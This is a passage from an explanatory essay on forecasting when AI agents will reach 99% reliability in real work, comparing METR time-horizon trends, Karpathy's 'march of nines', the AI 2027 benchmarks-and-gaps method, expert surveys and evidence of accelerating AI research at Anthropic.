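The date could be later than either version suggests. Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound, because developers may be unable to keep increasing computing power at the past rate and algorithmic progress may be slowing. Disagreement between judges could also keep the score below 99% even if the work were perfect. In METR's study, for instance, maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written code they reviewed. The survey's tasks also come with all the information needed to do them, so a score of 99% would not mean 99% in an office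 where the AI has to find that information first.

There are also reasons to expect 99% sooner. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, and progress on some harder work has since been much faster. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026, a 27-fold rise in the odds of success. If the odds kept rising at that rate, the score would reach 99% in mid-2028. But part of the rise came from better tools and higher spending limits, and those gains can't be repeated indefinitely, so this date is more a warning about extrapolation than a forecast. The survey's score could also reach 99% before the work is 99% correct if workers miss errors.

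### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who once led the team developing Tesla's self-driving AI, describes the path to reliability as a "march of nines", in which each additional nine, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. On this view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first of several equal stages. Driving fits the idea loosely, since Waymo's public service in Phoenix came 25 years after Pomerleau and Jochem's journey across America.

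If each added nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and if effort per year stays constant, then each nine takes the same amount of time. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, which takes about 3.3 halvings. The measured trends give very different estimates of how long that would take.

| Evidence | Time for failures to halve | Time for each further nine |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tasks, constant hazard | 4 months | 14 months |
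| METR's software tasks, logistic curve | 5 months | 17 months |
| METR's software tasks, Weibull curve | 6 months | 20 months |
| Princeton's two benchmarks, errors | 13 months | 3.5 years |
| Princeton's two benchmarks, shortfall in overall reliability | 25 months | 7 years |
| MIT's survey of written work | 2.2 to 2.8 years | 7 to 9 years |

The METR rows are for tasks of a fixed length and are calculated from METR's 131-day doubling time. The Princeton rows compare only the first and last models in the reliability study. The first, Claude 3 Haiku, was a small model even for 2024, so leading models probably improved more slowly.

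The nines in the table are evenly spaced, as Karpathy's claim would predict, because of the curves fitted to the data. At high success rates, all of these curves reduce failures by a constant factor in each period, whether or not real systems do, so the spacing doesn't test his claim. The best accuracy in the Princeton study was 80%, so none of its agents had yet reached the first nine on average. A proper test would follow the failure rate on one large set of tasks as successive models moved from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%.

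Mertens and colleagues also point out that the computing power behind leading models has already grown by several orders of magnitude. If that growth continued and each nine still took the same time, each would require far more computing than the last, so Karpathy's rule would predict the dates correctly but underestimate the work. His rule is most useful as a warning against treating a rise from 50% to 90% as most of the progress needed. A system at 90% still needs two more nines to meet Rabanser and colleagues' 99.9% threshold. At the rates in the table, that would take between two and a half and 18 years.

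### Adding up the remaining gaps

A forecaster can also list the differences between a benchmark and real work and estimate how long each will take to overcome. Lifland and Jurkovic did this in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. They wanted to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. An AI company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many copies of this system as it has research engineers, and each copy would complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

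Their method, "benchmarks and gaps", has three steps.

1. They estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks. They used five of its seven tasks and set the finish line at a score that beats about 95% of human attempts. An S-shaped curve fitted to past records gave a date in 2026.

2. They listed the gaps between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder. For each one, they estimated how many months it would take to close at the pace of progress in 2024. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates.

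3. They added the months together, shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research, and adjusted for the delay between a company having a model and releasing it.

The table gives each forecaster's median estimate in months.

| Gap | What the AI must add | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long software projects at 80% success, with clear instructions and tests supplied | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
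| Engineering complexity | The same in programs of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | No supplied tests and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several programs that must work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The projects AI companies actually work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
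| Other gaps | Anything the list left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The method is useful because it identifies what a benchmark leaves out. The feedback gap affects reliability most directly, because an agent without tests has to notice its own mistakes. The estimate for this gap is also among the least certain, with Lifland's 80% range running from less than a month to almost four years. He and Jurkovic based their estimates on how much RE-Bench scores fell when an agent could no longer make several attempts and keep the best, which only indirectly measures how well it works without feedback.

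Closing every gap on the list would still not make an agent as reliable as an employer needs. The milestones require 80% success on month-long projects, so one project in five could fail.

One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people misjudge which abilities a task requires and discover new gaps after AI has closed the old ones. A reply there is that this has happened, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. The coding evidence favours the objection. After agents could pass most of the tests on SWE-bench Verified, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the passing changes. The "other gaps" row allows for surprises like this, but by definition no one can estimate its value from data.

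The forecasts changed a good deal under criticism. Lifland's median from this method was 2028 in April 2025 and 2030 a month later, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095. He and Jurkovic later found an error in their code that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In one example, the speed-up at the halfway point should have been 1.87 times but came out as 3.06. Correcting the error delayed the median by about nine months. They also agreed with another critic that the RE-Bench dates conflicted with the time-horizon trend and that the model might be better without RE-Bench.

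In December 2025 the AI 2027 team published a new model that used METR's time horizons to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. By mid-2026 the team had lost confidence in horizons too. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that no one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. In 2025, Lifland had estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic had estimated six weeks. At METR's rate of growth, that difference shifts the forecast by more than two years.

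The team now gives most weight to uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. If U is the uplift, they assume that U − 1 doubles at a steady rate:

$$\text{time remaining} = D \times \log_2\frac{U_{\text{goal}} - 1}{U_{\text{now}} - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put the current uplift at 2, the goal at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That leaves 21 months, or until about spring 2028. The current uplift is uncertain, however. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A METR experiment found 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2, the wait would be 33 months.

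The team also compared its original scenario with what had happened and judged that progress had been 70% to 90% as fast as predicted. Naam disputes this for everyday work, where he calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those inside OpenAI and Google. Both assessments could be right, because the team graded a broad mix of predictions and Naam compared one measure of dependable work.

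### Asking experts

In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their field had moved towards human-level ability over the past 20 years. If the answer is a fraction f of the whole distance, and the pace never changes, the time remaining is

$$\text{years left} = 20 \times \frac{1-f}{f}$$

An answer of 10% implies another 180 years, and an answer of 20% implies 80. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) reports that Hanson's answers pointed to a century or more. One advantage of the method is that it asks people about what they have seen instead of what they imagine. But it depends on a constant pace. If the pace doubled every decade, an answer of 10% would imply only about 30 more years.

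Most surveys simply ask for dates. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) brings several of them together.

| Who answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by 2027, 50% by 2047 |
| The same survey | Every occupation could be automated | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI, then general AI | February 2028, then July 2033 |
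| A panel of 43 forecasters with strong records | Artificial general intelligence | 12% chance by 2043, 40% by 2070 |

The dates are hard to use for forecasting reliability because the questions don't specify a success rate. A machine that does a task "better" than people might make fewer errors, or it might produce better work on average and still fail more often. The 69-year difference between the first two rows also suggests that wording affects the answers more than evidence does. All the researchers answered before the advances of the past three years.

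Forecasts over a single year are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 88% for the best score on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, compared with an actual score of 81%. Part of this error may come from the benchmark, since its faulty problems made 88% almost impossible for a model that hadn't seen the answers. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected too little progress.

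Erdil argues that extrapolating from present abilities works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but badly for those it can't do at all. As evidence, he cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't mention answering general questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, which had become AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

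The Remote Labor Index is a more recent example. Extending a straight line from its first score through the 4.2% of early 2026 would have put complete success decades away, but by November the best agent was completing two-fifths of the projects.

For undemonstrated tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that a physical system can do them. AI developers can already match rough estimates of the brain's computing power and lifetime training, so they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that finding one will take between 10^30 operations, about the most that developers could have used so far, and 10^45, the most that evolution could have used. He treats each tenfold step in that range as equally likely to be enough. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves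 this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure is higher because developers, unlike evolution, can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computing. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that all the steps are equally likely, and there is little evidence for it.

His distinction is still useful, because a benchmark score combines the share of tasks AI has never done with its success rate on the rest. Trends are a reasonable guide to the success rate, at least for a few years, but they give little indication of when AI will first complete a new task, such as a robot cooking a full recipe or an agent organising a wedding.

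### Faster progress at Anthropic

All these forecast dates would come sooner if AI research sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that it has sped up at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there and estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

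Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate of the speedup as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The measure is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusion.

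The finding bears on reliability only indirectly, because a capabilities index rises when a model solves harder problems, whether or not it can solve the same problem every time. If horizons at every success rate grow together, doubling the pace would halve the lag between 50% and 99% success, from 2.2–3.1 years to 1.1–1.6 years. But across the 15 models in the Princeton study, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, and on GAIA reliability barely rose. Faster progress in capability could therefore widen the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably.

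The acceleration may also be narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the result. There is less sign of acceleration in work that needs judgement. The models that METR tested in November designed no evaluation that its researchers considered useful, and they were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

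Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the acceleration could reinforce itself. Progress depends on both computing power and better algorithms, and AI mainly speeds up the search for algorithms. She reasons that this search must go two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. The search depends on both experiments and researchers' work, so in a simple model where the two matter equally, the researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Because each improvement is harder to find than the last, she estimates that a speed-up of about ten times is needed today. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of 12 times. If better models keep speeding up the work that produces the next ones, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

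METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, so this possibility is hard to dismiss. Even so, the acceleration would bring dependable office work sooner only if it fixed the weaknesses that make agents fail there, such as misreading requests and not noticing mistakes. Faster research might soon do that, but METR's main measure can't detect whether it has.
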